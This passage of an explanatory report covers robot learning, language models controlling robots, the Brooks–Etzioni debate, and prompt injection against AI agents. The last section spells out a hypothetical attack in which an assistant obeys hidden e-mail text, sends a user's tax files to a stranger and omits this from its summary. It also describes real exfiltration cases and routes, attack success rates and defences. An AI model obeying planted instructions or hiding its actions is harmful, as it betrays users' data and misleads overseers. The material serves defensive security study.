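A policy trained this way can fail on a real robot if it relies on details that the simulator gets wrong. Rudin and colleagues reduced this risk by varying ground friction, adding noise to sensor readings and pushing the simulated robots at random. They also used a neural network to imitate the real robot's springy motors, which are hard to describe with equations. The real ANYmal could then climb stairs, but it was less reliable than in simulation because its laser scanner produced an imperfect map of the ground. The team limited it to 0.6 metres per second.

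Simulated training has since become even faster. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) describes simulated training that transfers to real two-legged robots. Bohlinger and Peters reduced the training time to 46 seconds on four graphics processors, not counting start-up, but they haven't tried the result on a real robot.

Simulation works best for the lowest layer of a robot's control, which handles movements like walking, because walking mostly involves rigid parts and hard ground. Figure trained its body controller entirely in simulation, using more than 200,000 parallel environments and over 1,000 hours of human motion data. Skills that involve cloth, liquids or delicate contact are harder to simulate, so they still depend more on real demonstrations.

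Practice in the real world isn't always slow either. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) developed a method that teaches a quadruped to walk in 20 minutes. *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), a survey, notes that the method works in real as well as simulated environments. Walking suits this kind of practice because a robot that falls can often stand up and continue without anyone restoring the scene.

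### Time, damage and a changing body

Grid Robotics adds three constraints: time, irreversibility and a body that changes.

Longer reasoning can make a software agent more accurate, but it can make a robot more dangerous because the robot's surroundings keep moving while its language model reasons. If ten seconds pass between the sensors capturing information and the resulting action taking effect, a person walking at 1.4 metres per second has moved 14 metres. In one simulated test of city navigation, letting time run while the models reasoned multiplied collisions by 12.3.

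Urgent reactions are usually handled by a fast monitor that can stop the robot without waiting for the language model. But a moving arm takes time to stop. If the user says "not the red cup, the blue one" during a grasp, the harness can cancel the skill immediately, but it must confirm that the arm has stopped before sending a conflicting command.

Many physical actions are reversible. A robot can usually put a cup back where it found it, but it can't restore a broken cup from a snapshot. Grid Robotics therefore recommends checking actions beforehand and enforcing limits on force and speed in the lower layers, where a mistake by the language model can't override them.

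A robot's body also changes as it works. Motors heat up and batteries run down, so the same command can produce a weaker or later movement. Some motors switch off when they overheat and stay off until someone restarts them. Cameras can shift and gripper pads wear down.

In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how hardware changes affect vision-language-action models. They kept the simulated tasks the same and changed one thing about the robot arm or its set-up at a time, such as the camera's position, the strength of the motors' response or the size of the gripper pads. They tested eleven kinds of change, each at five levels of severity. On average, eight models succeeded 93.2% of the time with the normal set-up, 91.4% at the lowest level, 76.7% at the middle level and 50.9% at the highest.

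Moving the main camera did the most harm, cutting success to 44.8% at the middle level. Misreporting the arm's position to the models had almost no effect, because they seemed to rely on the camera images instead. But when the researchers gave one model's low-level controller the same kind of error, so that the arm moved wrongly, an error of two centimetres cut success on one group of tasks from 96% to 47%.

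An error in the arm's sense of direction barely affected one model, X-VLA. It outputs a position for the hand to reach, whereas other models output a movement from the hand's current position. Cui and colleagues suggest that a fixed target lets the robot keep correcting the remaining error, while errors in relative movements add up.

The fall to 50.9% measures sensitivity to large changes rather than the effect of ordinary wear. The highest level includes moving the camera 50 degrees around the workspace and making the motors respond 50% too strongly or too weakly, which is more like switching to a different set-up. At the lowest level, the loss was under two percentage points. All the tests were in simulation and used one type of arm.

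A robot may be able to detect some of these changes by itself. *Reflective VLA* (2026) points out that a change in calibration is hard to recognise from a single picture, but a model can infer it by comparing its actions with their results. For example, a robot whose hand always lands to the left of its target could infer that its calibration has changed.

### Live software and simulated robots

The contrast so far has mostly been between a coding sandbox and a real robot, but it looks different if the software is live and the robot is simulated.

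Live websites and shared databases can change while an agent is deciding what to do, and an agent can't take back an e-mail it has sent. Timing matters even more in markets, where the price may change if an agent takes ten seconds to decide on a trade. The agent can sell what it bought by mistake, but only at the new price. Some trading programs react in microseconds, far faster than the one-millisecond cycle of Figure's body controller. A firm that used a slow language model for trading would also need fast programs underneath it.

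Grid Robotics accepts that web and computer-use agents face milder forms of time pressure and irreversibility, but sees no close digital counterpart to a changing body. Changes to an agent's harness or to the websites it uses are at least a partial counterpart. In the Polar test, an unfamiliar harness reduced a model's success at fixing bugs by a larger proportion than the highest level of hardware change did for the robot models. A button on a website can also move overnight. However, a harness doesn't wear out with use, and a developer can often go back to the old version.

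| | Coding sandbox | Live website or market | Simulated robot | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | Mostly readable | Partly hidden | Fully available to the trainer | Estimated from sensors |
| Checking the result | Automatic tests | Records, if the agent has access | Exact calculation | Sensors, judges or people |
| Time | Can pause | Keeps running | Can pause | Keeps running |
| Copying and resetting | Cheap | Usually only the owner can | Cheap | No exact copy |
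| Undoing a mistake | Restore a snapshot | Sometimes compensate | Restore a snapshot | Sometimes repair |
| Tools or body | Stay fixed | May change with an update | Change only if programmed to | Wear with use |

Most of the differences between acting in software and acting with a body are differences of degree. A simulated robot has more in common with a coding sandbox than with a real robot, and a live market shares several problems with a real robot. Hidden state, slow or uncertain checks, scarce data, deadlines and irreversible actions occur both in software and with bodies, though real robots usually have all of them at once.

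Continuously controlling motors is different in kind from calling software tools, but a robot's lower layers of control can hide the difference from the language model. If the robot has a reliable skill for picking up a cup, the model can call it once and wait for the result. The difference matters again if the skill fails halfway, because the robot may then be holding a hot drink over someone's lap, and doing nothing isn't necessarily safe.

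At every level, only software environments can be copied exactly. A website consists of data, so its owner could make an exact copy, even if an agent has no permission to do so. A simulated kitchen is only a model of a real one, so however easy it is to reset, someone still has to check whether what works in the simulation also works in the real kitchen.

Acting with a body also differs in kind from acting in software because a robot's actions gradually wear down the body that carries out the next ones. A program will do the same thing after a million runs if its inputs and surroundings stay the same, but a gripper won't. Engineers therefore have to keep testing a robot's skills for as long as it is in use.

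## Whether a robot is just another tool

If a language model can fetch a cup by calling a grasping skill and waiting for the result, a robot looks like another tool, alongside the search engine and the calculator. AI researchers debated a similar idea long before language models could call tools. Around 1990, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that building intelligence should start with machines that sense and move. Oren Etzioni, one of the makers of the Internet Softbot, replied that software was also a real environment, and a more convenient one. Neither had a capable general-purpose model to test, but in 2026 several teams connected such models to robots.

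### Brooks's argument

Much of AI research at the time rested on the *symbol system hypothesis*, the idea that intelligence consists of operations on symbols, such as names for objects and their relations. On this view, a reasoning program doesn't need to know what its symbols refer to, and other engineers can connect it to cameras and motors later. Brooks (1990), in *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, proposed the *physical grounding hypothesis* instead. It holds that a system can be intelligent only if its representations are tied to the physical world through its own sensors and motors. His case has three premises:

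- Sensing and moving are the hard part of intelligence. Evolution spent most of its time on them, and language, expert knowledge and reasoning followed quickly.
- AI researchers leave this part out. They give their programs a simplified description of the world, so the programs never have to find out what is there.
- A machine that senses its surroundings has little need for an internal description of them, because "the world is its own best model". The world is always up to date and leaves out no detail.

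Brooks concluded that researchers should build complete robots by starting with simple behaviours, such as avoiding obstacles, and adding more complex ones on top.

### How much evolution's timetable proves

Brooks writes that the first single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, the first fish 550 million years ago, humans in roughly their present form 2.5 million years ago, and writing less than 5,000 years ago. By these dates, humans have existed for about the last 0.07% of the history of life.

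But on the same dates, 84% of that history passed before the first fish, so most of the time was spent evolving cells rather than eyes and limbs. The step from fish to humans still took about 220 times as long as humans have existed, which supports a weaker version of Brooks's point. The time evolution took is also a doubtful measure of how hard something is to engineer. Evolution had no goal, and every intermediate animal had to survive, whereas an engineer can bolt on a wheel.

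Brooks considered another explanation for the timetable, that progress sped up because symbols had evolved. If so, researchers could skip the early stages and start with symbols too. He answered that robots built around symbols performed worse than robots like his own, and that symbols developed without a body don't fit the sensors and motors they later have to work with. The first point rested on the robots of the 1980s, so better symbol-based robots could overturn it.

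### Real environments without robots

Brooks's example of a simplified world is a classic puzzle in which a monkey has to reach some bananas. The program receives a description of the boxes, the bananas and what is above what, and works out a plan. It can't tell whether the bananas are rotten, because the description leaves that out. Whoever wrote the description had already perceived the scene and decided what mattered.

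Even a robot with cameras can miss changes around it. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) describes Shakey, a robot from the late 1960s that sensed its surroundings, built a model of them and then planned inside the model. It worked in specially prepared rooms and was still extremely slow. If someone moved a block during a run, Shakey didn't perceive the move, though it might notice the change later if the block mattered to its task.

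Etzioni (1993) argued in *Intelligence without Robots* that even if researchers ought to study complete agents in real environments, they don't need robots to do so, because an operating system or a database is a real environment that people use for real work. Nor is using robots sufficient, since problems of perception and mobility can distract researchers from core questions of AI such as planning. Software experiments are also cheaper and need less specialised skill.

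*Building Softbots for UNIX*, by Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, describes an early softbot named Rodney. Users logged in and out and renamed or deleted files while Rodney worked, so it had to keep checking for changes. If a user asked it to find the file named "core-dump", it could also satisfy the request by renaming some other file "core-dump". The team therefore had to mark certain goals as things to find out without changing them.

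This answers the charge that AI without robots must happen in toy worlds. But a Unix file comes with a name and an owner, and a command returns both without noise. Brooks complained about ready-made descriptions of this kind, though programmers wrote this one for practical use rather than for an AI experiment. Etzioni counted the absence of sensor noise as an advantage because he considered such problems peripheral. Brooks considered them the main problem, and much of the disagreement comes from this difference.

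### Cans and cups of tea

Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered around offices and took empty drink cans from desks. It had no central plan, and its behaviours did not send each other messages. One behaviour drove the robot until its arm lined up with a can. The arm started to move when it detected that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between the fingers. If a person placed a can in the hand, the hand still closed and the arm pulled back. Herbert needed no record of what it had already done, because the position of the can and the state of the wheels determined when each part acted.

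Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, accepted that this works when the surroundings contain enough cues, as in a jigsaw puzzle. The pieces on the table determine whether the next one fits, and a correct placement never spoils a later one.

When making tea for guests, pouring and stirring could work the way Herbert's arm did, but someone first has to check that there are enough cups and biscuits for everyone, and stack the tray so that nothing falls on the way to the parlour. These tasks depend on the number of guests and the route, which no one can see by looking at the teapot. Kirsh lists other activities with the same difficulty, including predicting what other people will do, preparing for events beyond the range of the senses, following a recipe and most uses of language.

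In Kirsh's view, these activities need *concepts*, which let a creature recognise the same property in different things and combine it with other ideas. For example, someone who hears that a friend has broken his legs will look out for a person on crutches, even though nothing they can see at that moment contains this information. Kirsh doesn't dispute that the world is the best source of facts about what is in front of the robot, but he denies that those facts are enough for most of what people do.

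One compromise is to put a reasoning program on top of fast, simple behaviours. Several researchers were trying this in 1990, but Brooks rejected it. He thought the fast layer would improve performance a little and push the reasoning program's limitations "a bit further into the future". Robots controlled by language models now have roughly this structure.

### General models at the controls

In 2022, Google's SayCan used a language model to divide a chore such as cleaning up a spill into steps, but other software had to turn each step into movement. A year later, Google trained a model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations to make RT-2, the first vision-language-action model, which could output gripper positions itself. Williams (2026) recounts this history in *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* and explains what changed in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra,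 a general-purpose model that was unusually good at 3D modelling. People wondered whether it could also control a robot, and found that it could specify gripper positions directly. One OpenAI employee gave it a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and on its fifth attempt it painted a good picture of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The broadest set of tests is in *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a joint report published by SenseNova. It covers twelve simulated settings with robot arms, dexterous hands, humanoids and mobile robots. Before testing, Astra studied any available demonstrations of a task and wrote itself a package of notes, reference movements and code, but its weights stayed the same. In most settings it could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. Under these conditions it succeeded more than 95% of the time on several established benchmarks and 81.9%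 of the time on RoboDojo, a test of two-armed manipulation. On BEHAVIOR, a set of 100 long household tasks, it completed 37 without extra steps.

Astra's performance depends heavily on the set-up. The table shows success rates on RoboDojo. π0.5 is a vision-language-action model that had further training on RoboDojo's own demonstrations.

| Set-up | Success rate |
|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6.9% |
| Astra sets subgoals and π0.5 carries them out | 5.8% |
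| Astra sends joint angles | 9.7% |
| Astra sends hand positions | 15.6% |
| Astra reviews π0.5's proposed movements, four at a time | 25.8% |
| Astra sends hand positions after studying demonstrations | 29.7% |
| Astra studies demonstrations and reviews π0.5's movements | 54.2% |
| Astra studies demonstrations and may take ten times as many steps | 81.9% |

The extra steps helped because Astra often detected a failed grasp and tried again. In these simulations, a failed attempt had little consequence, and the simulation paused while the model reasoned. RoboDojo's usual limits allow 8 to 76 seconds of robot movement, while Astra spent an average of 55 minutes computing.

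### Eight real robots

The SenseNova researchers then tried Astra on eight real robots without demonstrations. People gave it written descriptions of each robot's limits and tools, and sometimes advice about the task. It picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 trials. On a mobile robot, it completed only 9 of 23 navigation and search trials and never found the vacuum cleaner.

Astra never inserted a plug into a socket in 11 attempts on three arms. On one arm, it gripped the plug without checking whether the plug could be inserted with that grip. On another, the cameras had a poor view of the pins and the socket. A failed push often made the arm collide with the socket, which triggered a protective stop and ended the trial, whereas a simulator would have let the trial continue. In one attempt, Astra made 117 tool calls, stopped pushing when the plug barely moved, backed away by 2.2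 millimetres and reported that it couldn't confirm the insertion.

Robots completed other tasks, but slowly. A two-armed robot put pens into a holder in both attempts, taking 11 to 14 minutes each time. Another robot took 196 minutes to fold a dark-blue cloth. The two-armed robot succeeded in all 14 of its reported runs, but these were demonstrations, so they don't give a reliable success rate.

The same robot also solved a problem that a single arm had failed to solve. It had to put a flower into a vase, but the camera on the wrist holding the flower couldn't see the vase's opening. Astra moved the free arm until its wrist camera could see the opening, then inserted the flower. Human operators rarely use an arm this way when they record demonstrations, because they can usually see the scene directly.

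### A 30-second run that took almost three hours

How well a model can operate a robot depends heavily on what it has to control. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, the Galbot team (2026) had Astra generate the detailed movements needed to walk a simulated humanoid through an obstacle course. One 30-second run required 250 model calls averaging 39.86 seconds each, or about 2.8 hours of waiting, with the physics paused during every call. Astra's stability and forward progress improved over five attempts, but it never reached the goal.

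On a real Unitree G1 humanoid, the SenseNova researchers gave Astra much simpler commands: turn to a heading, walk forward for up to a second and a half, and stop. The manufacturer's controller moved the legs. Astra walked the robot to a table and stopped without touching it in all three trials, each of which took 12 to 18 tool calls and 8 to 13 minutes. The same robot picked up a plush toy in two of three trials, and each success took well over an hour. Waiting for the model took up about 90% of the time.

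A real kitchen keeps changing while the model decides what to do. The SenseNova researchers built a simulated flat where time kept running, and asked Astra to make breakfast and do other chores. In one run, Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but each decision took several seconds, so it turned the burner off about 90 seconds too late and the egg charred. In another run, Astra opened the refrigerator to put away some milk, turned to carrying fruit and left the door open for almost eight minutes. These are a few selected examples, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

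### Piano, laundry and knots

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) reports a broader comparison of models from late November. Each model controlled a simulated Unitree G1 through a coding harness. The model practised a task in five episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and then tried the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details.

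GPT-6.2 Astra, the newer version, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. Astra succeeded in every episode of four tasks: playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding numbers on an abacus, fitting a part onto a cart and walking the robot to a goal. The other two models also reached the goal in every walking episode. On the remaining six tasks, Astra succeeded in only 21 of 60 episodes. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and the models together put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes.

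Tests on real robot arms suggest that such gaps can close quickly. The robotics company XDOF had models control a two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology publication 量子位, the average success rate rose from 19.6% with GPT-6 Astra to 41.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra two months later. Success at picking up bread with tongs rose from 10% to 90%. The new model was also the first in XDOF's test to tie a knot and to unfold a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in all 143 valid attempts.

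Each model made 480 attempts, so chance can't explain a rise of that size. The new model still failed more often than it succeeded, but XDOF expects its test to become too easy soon.

### Where the skill might come from

One explanation is that Astra's ability carried over from text, code and images. Its skill at 3D modelling fits this, and so does the way it prepared to use one of the real robots, which was ordinary work for a coding agent. It read the manufacturer's documentation, tried out the sensors and controllers, and wrote its own description of the robot. Along the way, it found a message type that differed from the manual.

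Another explanation is that OpenAI trained the model on robot data. In *Astra上线近90天后，机器人“大脑”企业心态变了*, an article in the Chinese financial press, 胡 (2026) cites several people in the industry who say that OpenAI spent a lot of money on data, including robot data, before Astra's release. The article doesn't name them, give an amount, or explain how OpenAI used the data. The claim is plausible, since RT-2 learned to move a gripper from a fairly small number of demonstrations. But if Astra had learned mainly by copying such recordings, it would be surprising for it to move a spare arm just to get a better view, because demonstrations rarely include that.

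These explanations can both be true. Separating them would require training the same model with and without the robot data, which only the developer can do. Claude Fable 5.2's results don't separate them either, because they don't show what its training data contained.

The control layers beneath the model are a third explanation, which can be checked by direct comparison. On BEHAVIOR, Astra completed 1% of tasks when it had to specify every joint angle, and 37% when it specified where each hand should go and an ordinary kinematics program calculated the arm angles. With a real pair of dexterous hands, it failed to grasp a toy in all three attempts using code it wrote itself, and succeeded in all three using grasping scripts written by a person.

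The Galbot team also measured how Astra and π0.5 divided the work when Astra could accept or replace the movements π0.5 proposed. On ten RoboDojo tasks, the combination succeeded in 48% of attempts and Astra alone in 26%. In the combined system, 85.6% of the movement steps came from π0.5. With dexterous hands, Astra alone scored 16.6 out of 100 and π0.5 alone 44.2. Together they scored 61.6, with Astra changing about 12% of the steps.

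But the lower layer doesn't explain all of the results. On another set of tasks, mostly picking up and placing objects with one arm, Astra succeeded in 49 of 50 attempts without π0.5 and 46 of 50 with it, while π0.5 alone succeeded in 18. Those tasks were new to π0.5, so its suggestions were often poor. When Astra gave π0.5 subgoals on RoboDojo without checking the movements, the pair did no better than π0.5 alone.

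The comparisons suggest that a good lower layer is essential for walking and controlling fingers, but much less important for moving a simple gripper around a table. In the gripper tasks, most of the skill must come from Astra itself, whether it learned that skill from text or from robot data.

### What is left of Brooks's case

The tests are evidence against Brooks's conclusion that researchers must begin with robots. Astra and its competitors were already strong at office work and programming when people started connecting them to arms and humanoids. If OpenAI did buy robot data, it was adding to a model that already had extensive other training. Etzioni was right that researchers don't need to start with robots. His other claim also has some support, since π0.5 learned from robot data and can't do most of RoboDojo by itself.

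Brooks's premise that sensing and moving are hard has held up better. The models can explain what a washing machine is for, but they still can't put a sock in one. The plug tests are also evidence that perception and contact aren't peripheral, at least for tasks like putting a plug in a socket. The evolutionary argument behind the premise is no stronger, though. It implied that reasoning would come easily after movement, but AI developers have made a lot of progress on reasoning first. XDOF's results suggest that movement may not stay so far behind.

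His complaint about simplified worlds now applies to many robot simulators. A simulator that pauses for an hour of reasoning and gives collisions no consequences leaves out much of what makes a real kitchen difficult, even if its physics is detailed. High scores in simulation didn't carry over to the plug. Etzioni's reply still holds for live software, because agents there deal with real files and customers and the complaint doesn't apply in the same way.

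The claim that the world is its own best model fits some of these cases better than others. Brooks added that the trick is to sense the world "appropriately and often enough". Much of Astra's success in simulation came from repeatedly looking and correcting, and moving the spare camera to look into the vase is a good example of sensing appropriately. The egg charred because the robot couldn't look and react often enough. Kirsh's objection better explains the refrigerator door being left open. The robot could have seen the door at any time, but it had no reason to look back unless it remembered opening it.

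Brooks was too pessimistic about putting a reasoning program on top of fast controllers, since the combination can do far more than either part alone, but he was right that the reasoning program's slowness would remain a problem. For now, a robot can serve as just another tool when it has reliable low-level skills and nothing around it requires a new decision before the next call. In XDOF's tests, the average wait for each new set of movements fell from 15 seconds to 10.1 in two months. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach one second in about a year, which would still be too slow to keep a humanoid balanced.

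## Hostile instructions hidden in what tools return

An agent has to read what its tools return, and strangers write much of that text. Anyone can send an e-mail, put up a web page or report a bug in a public software project. Yang and colleagues found that altered search results can make a model repeat a false fact. An attacker can also plant an instruction, for example to send private files to an outside address. If the model follows it, the attacker can use every tool the agent has.

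Security researchers call this attack *prompt injection*. The programmer Simon Willison named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types a database command into a web form and the website runs it. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes prompt injection, in which the user is usually the victim, from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules.

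### One stream of text

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never runs the input as a command. Language models have no equivalent, because the user's request and the tool results share one context, which the network processes as a single stream. Special markers can show where a tool result begins and ends, and a model can learn in training to give less weight to instructions between them. But nothing in the network enforces this, so a well-written instruction in a tool result can still change what the model does next.

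A model that ignored every instruction in a tool result would be safe from this attack but much less useful. For example, the agent that filed an expense claim in the second version of OSWorld had to follow a tutorial. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that even a tool's documentation works by changing the agent's behaviour, and compares prompt injection to a program that loads new code while it runs. The agent has to work out which instructions serve the user's purpose, and attackers write malicious instructions to look as if they serve it.

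### An e-mail that requests files

Suppose an assistant can read a user's e-mail, open files and send messages. The user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message, from a stranger, looks like an invoice, but below it in tiny type is a request for AI assistants to forward the user's tax files. A successful attack would go like this:

1. The model calls the mail tool, and the harness adds all the messages to the context, including the tiny type.
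2. The model should now write the summary. Instead it treats the request as part of its task and writes a call to find the tax files.
3. The harness checks the call. Its form is correct and the user has let the assistant open files, so the harness runs it.
4. The model writes a call that sends the files to the stranger. This call is valid too.
5. The model writes the summary and leaves out the forwarding.

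The stranger never broke into the account. Checks of form and permission don't stop these calls, because the user might have wanted any of them on another day. The attacker doesn't need to pick a victim either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 notes that an attacker can send the same e-mail to a thousand inboxes and affect every vulnerable agent that summarises it.

The security firm PromptArmor demonstrated a similar attack on Antigravity, Google's coding program, in 2025. According to Willison, the planted text was in one-pixel type on a web page that looked like a software guide. Google's Gemini model collected login credentials and code from the user's workspace, then sent them out by having a browser agent visit a malicious site. Criminals have used the method too. AgentWiki's *Lethal trifecta* describes an attack on the coding tool Cline that began when an AI agent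 sorting bug reports read the title of one. The attack ended with stolen publishing credentials and a malicious release of the software.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an agent is open to data theft when it has three things at once:

- access to private data
- exposure to text or images that an attacker can control
- a way to send information out.

The e-mail assistant has all three, and removing any one of them blocks the theft. If it can't reach private files or messages, it has nothing to steal. If it reads only text from trusted people, it never receives the stranger's request. If it can't send anything out, it may still open the tax files, but it can't pass them on.

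Closing every route through which an agent can leak data is hard. An agent that can load an image from the web can put stolen data into the image's address, and the attacker's server records the address when the request arrives. A link can carry data the same way if the user clicks it, and the *MosaicLeaks* study showed that even ordinary search queries can give away private facts. Willison lists attacks on more than a dozen products, including Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack and ChatGPT, and says the makers fixed almost all of the flaws promptly, usually by closing such a route.

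The makers can't do this for users who combine tools from different sources, which the Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes easy. A single tool can also meet all three conditions. GitHub's official MCP server could read public bug reports and private code, and propose code changes that could expose the private code.

Even if the assistant can't send data out, the stranger's e-mail could still make it delete files or put a false deadline in the summary. AgentWiki mentions a "Rule of Two" from security researchers at Meta, under which an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties. This rule covers more of these cases because its third property includes changing things as well as sending data. Many useful agents need all three, so developers also have to know how well a model resists hidden instructions.

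### How testers measure resistance

*AgentDojo* (2024) introduced the best-known early benchmark, with 97 realistic tasks and 629 security tests. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes its setup, in which the agent works with simulated e-mail, banking, travel booking or team chat. Each test pairs a user's task, such as summarising unread mail, with an attacker's goal, such as sending calendar entries to an outside server. The attack text appears where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an e-mail. A program then checks whether the agent did what the attacker wanted, such as sending the data or moving money.

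The benchmark also checks whether the agent can carry out the attacker's goal when a user openly asks for it, because an agent that can't would look secure when it is only incompetent. Testers also measure how often the agent completes ordinary tasks, since an agent that does nothing would resist every attack.

The attacks in the original AgentDojo were fairly simple. A harder test comes from the security firm Gray Swan, which ran public competitions with AI companies and government institutes in Britain and the United States. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe one in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* For its benchmark, Gray Swan selected 1,804 of the competitors' attacks that worked on many models, across 37 scenarios in coding, tool use and computer use. Anthropic published these results in September 2026:

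| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 9.2% of cases against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another company, and in 24% to 53% of cases against most of the others. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded most often when it worked through a screen (4.1%) and least often when it used ordinary tool calls (0.0%).

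These rates depend heavily on the version of the test. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts when Anthropic released the model, less than half the later figure. By September, the results covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and the test conditions had changed.

TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests in August 2026, instructions hidden in e-mails, web pages and other tool results succeeded 2.94% to 3.77% of the time, depending on the model. When the attack came in the user's own message, GPT-5.6 Sol failed about 0.05% of the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests differ too much to rank their models against each other, but the higher failure rate for tool results is consistent with the difficulty of deciding how far to trust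 them.

### Low rates and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on an older model worked 4.7% of the time. At that rate, this formula predicts a 38% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%.

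An attack that worked less than 5% of the time on a single attempt did become a serious risk over a hundred attempts, but the risk grew more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. For example, suppose attacks never work in 37% of situations and work 7.5% of the time in the rest. The chance of at least one success would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 34% after ten and 63% after a hundred, almost exactly the measured rates. Another hundred attempts would add almost nothing, because attacks would already have succeeded in nearly every situation where they can work.

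An attacker can also spread the attempts over many victims. At Fable 5.1's rate of 0.1%, an e-mail sent to a million inboxes would succeed about a thousand times on average. Real e-mails would probably succeed less often, since Gray Swan picked attacks that had already worked on several models. But each victim would receive only one suspicious message, so people might not notice a pattern.

### Attackers who learn

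Testing a model against a fixed list of attacks doesn't measure how well it resists new ones, so Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that improves its attacks by trying them on models. The newest version of Shade trained on the same 40 coding scenarios in which it was later tested, and had 200 attempts at each. The table shows the results with the models' extended thinking turned on, both with and without a filter that inspects what tools return.

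| Model | Successful attempts, no filter | Successful attempts, with filter | Scenarios broken at least once, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

Opus 5 followed the hidden instructions in 0.4% of single attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, and in 91% here. Anthropic stresses that this attacker has unrealistic advantages, because a real one usually can't practise on the exact target and risks detection with every attempt. That objection is fair for a company's private agent but less convincing for a popular coding program, because an attacker can buy a copy and practise on it privately.

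Working through a screen was much safer in Anthropic's tests. An earlier Shade attacker succeeded twice in 2,800 attempts against Fable 5.1. Success rates were much higher in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that a single attack through the screen worked 17.8% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, and that 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

### Training and filters

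Developers can train a model on attacks and reward it for continuing with the user's task. This adds no delay when the agent runs, and is probably one reason the rates have fallen so far. But too much of this training might make a model ignore a useful tutorial. *StepGuard* (2026) describes a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, that includes helpful instructions from third parties, so a model can't do well just by rejecting them all.

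Willison's main objection is that there are endless ways to phrase an attack, so no amount of practice can guarantee protection. The results with the stronger Shade attacker support him, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never be fully solved. The best reply is that people also fall for fraudulent e-mails, and companies still let them read mail. A defence that fails once in a thousand attempts is worth having if the agent can't do much harm when it fails, but it isn't enough for an agent that can empty a bank account.

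As a second check, Anthropic uses one filter to flag tool results that look like attacks before the model acts on them, and another to block dangerous tool calls. In a test with 110 browser scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in ten scenarios without these safeguards and in none with them.

Willison distrusts such products. Sellers often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, but he considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. In the coding tests, the filter on tool results stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that would otherwise have worked on Fable 5.1, but an attack still succeeded within 200 attempts in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

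Anthropic replies that an attack has to get past both filters, which look at different things. The browser result is encouraging, but the attacks were prepared against an older model, Opus 4.7, so they weren't tailored to the new defences. Even if the 110 scenarios were a random sample of real situations, a result of zero would be compatible with up to 2.7% of situations being vulnerable.

Filters can also interfere with each other. Fable 5.1 has a separate filter against misuse for hacking, which passes suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger Shade attacker, the filter passed on about 64% of requests. Every successful attack came through the older model, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the rest, because the filter had removed the most suspicious requests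 and may have left it with easier attacks.

### Asking the user

A harness can also ask the user to approve risky actions before the agent takes them. In the e-mail example, the user would probably stop the attack if asked whether the assistant may send three tax files to an unknown address. The harness should write this request itself from the actual tool call, because a deceived model might describe the call misleadingly.

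But users may stop reading requests that come too often, just as they may ignore a world model's warnings after too many false alarms. The agent also can't work overnight if it needs an answer every few minutes. Willison reports that Anthropic has made "auto mode" the default in its coding program for several plans. In this mode, the two filters make most of the decisions that users used to make.

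Confirmation works better if it is rare. A harness could let the assistant write freely to the user's regular contacts and ask the user to confirm only new recipients or unusual attachments. This rule would stop a stranger, but not an attacker who controls a regular contact's account.

### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

The defences so far all depend on a model or a person recognising something suspicious. CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) limits what an attack can do even if it goes unnoticed. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which builds on CaMeL, describes how CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an ordinary program.

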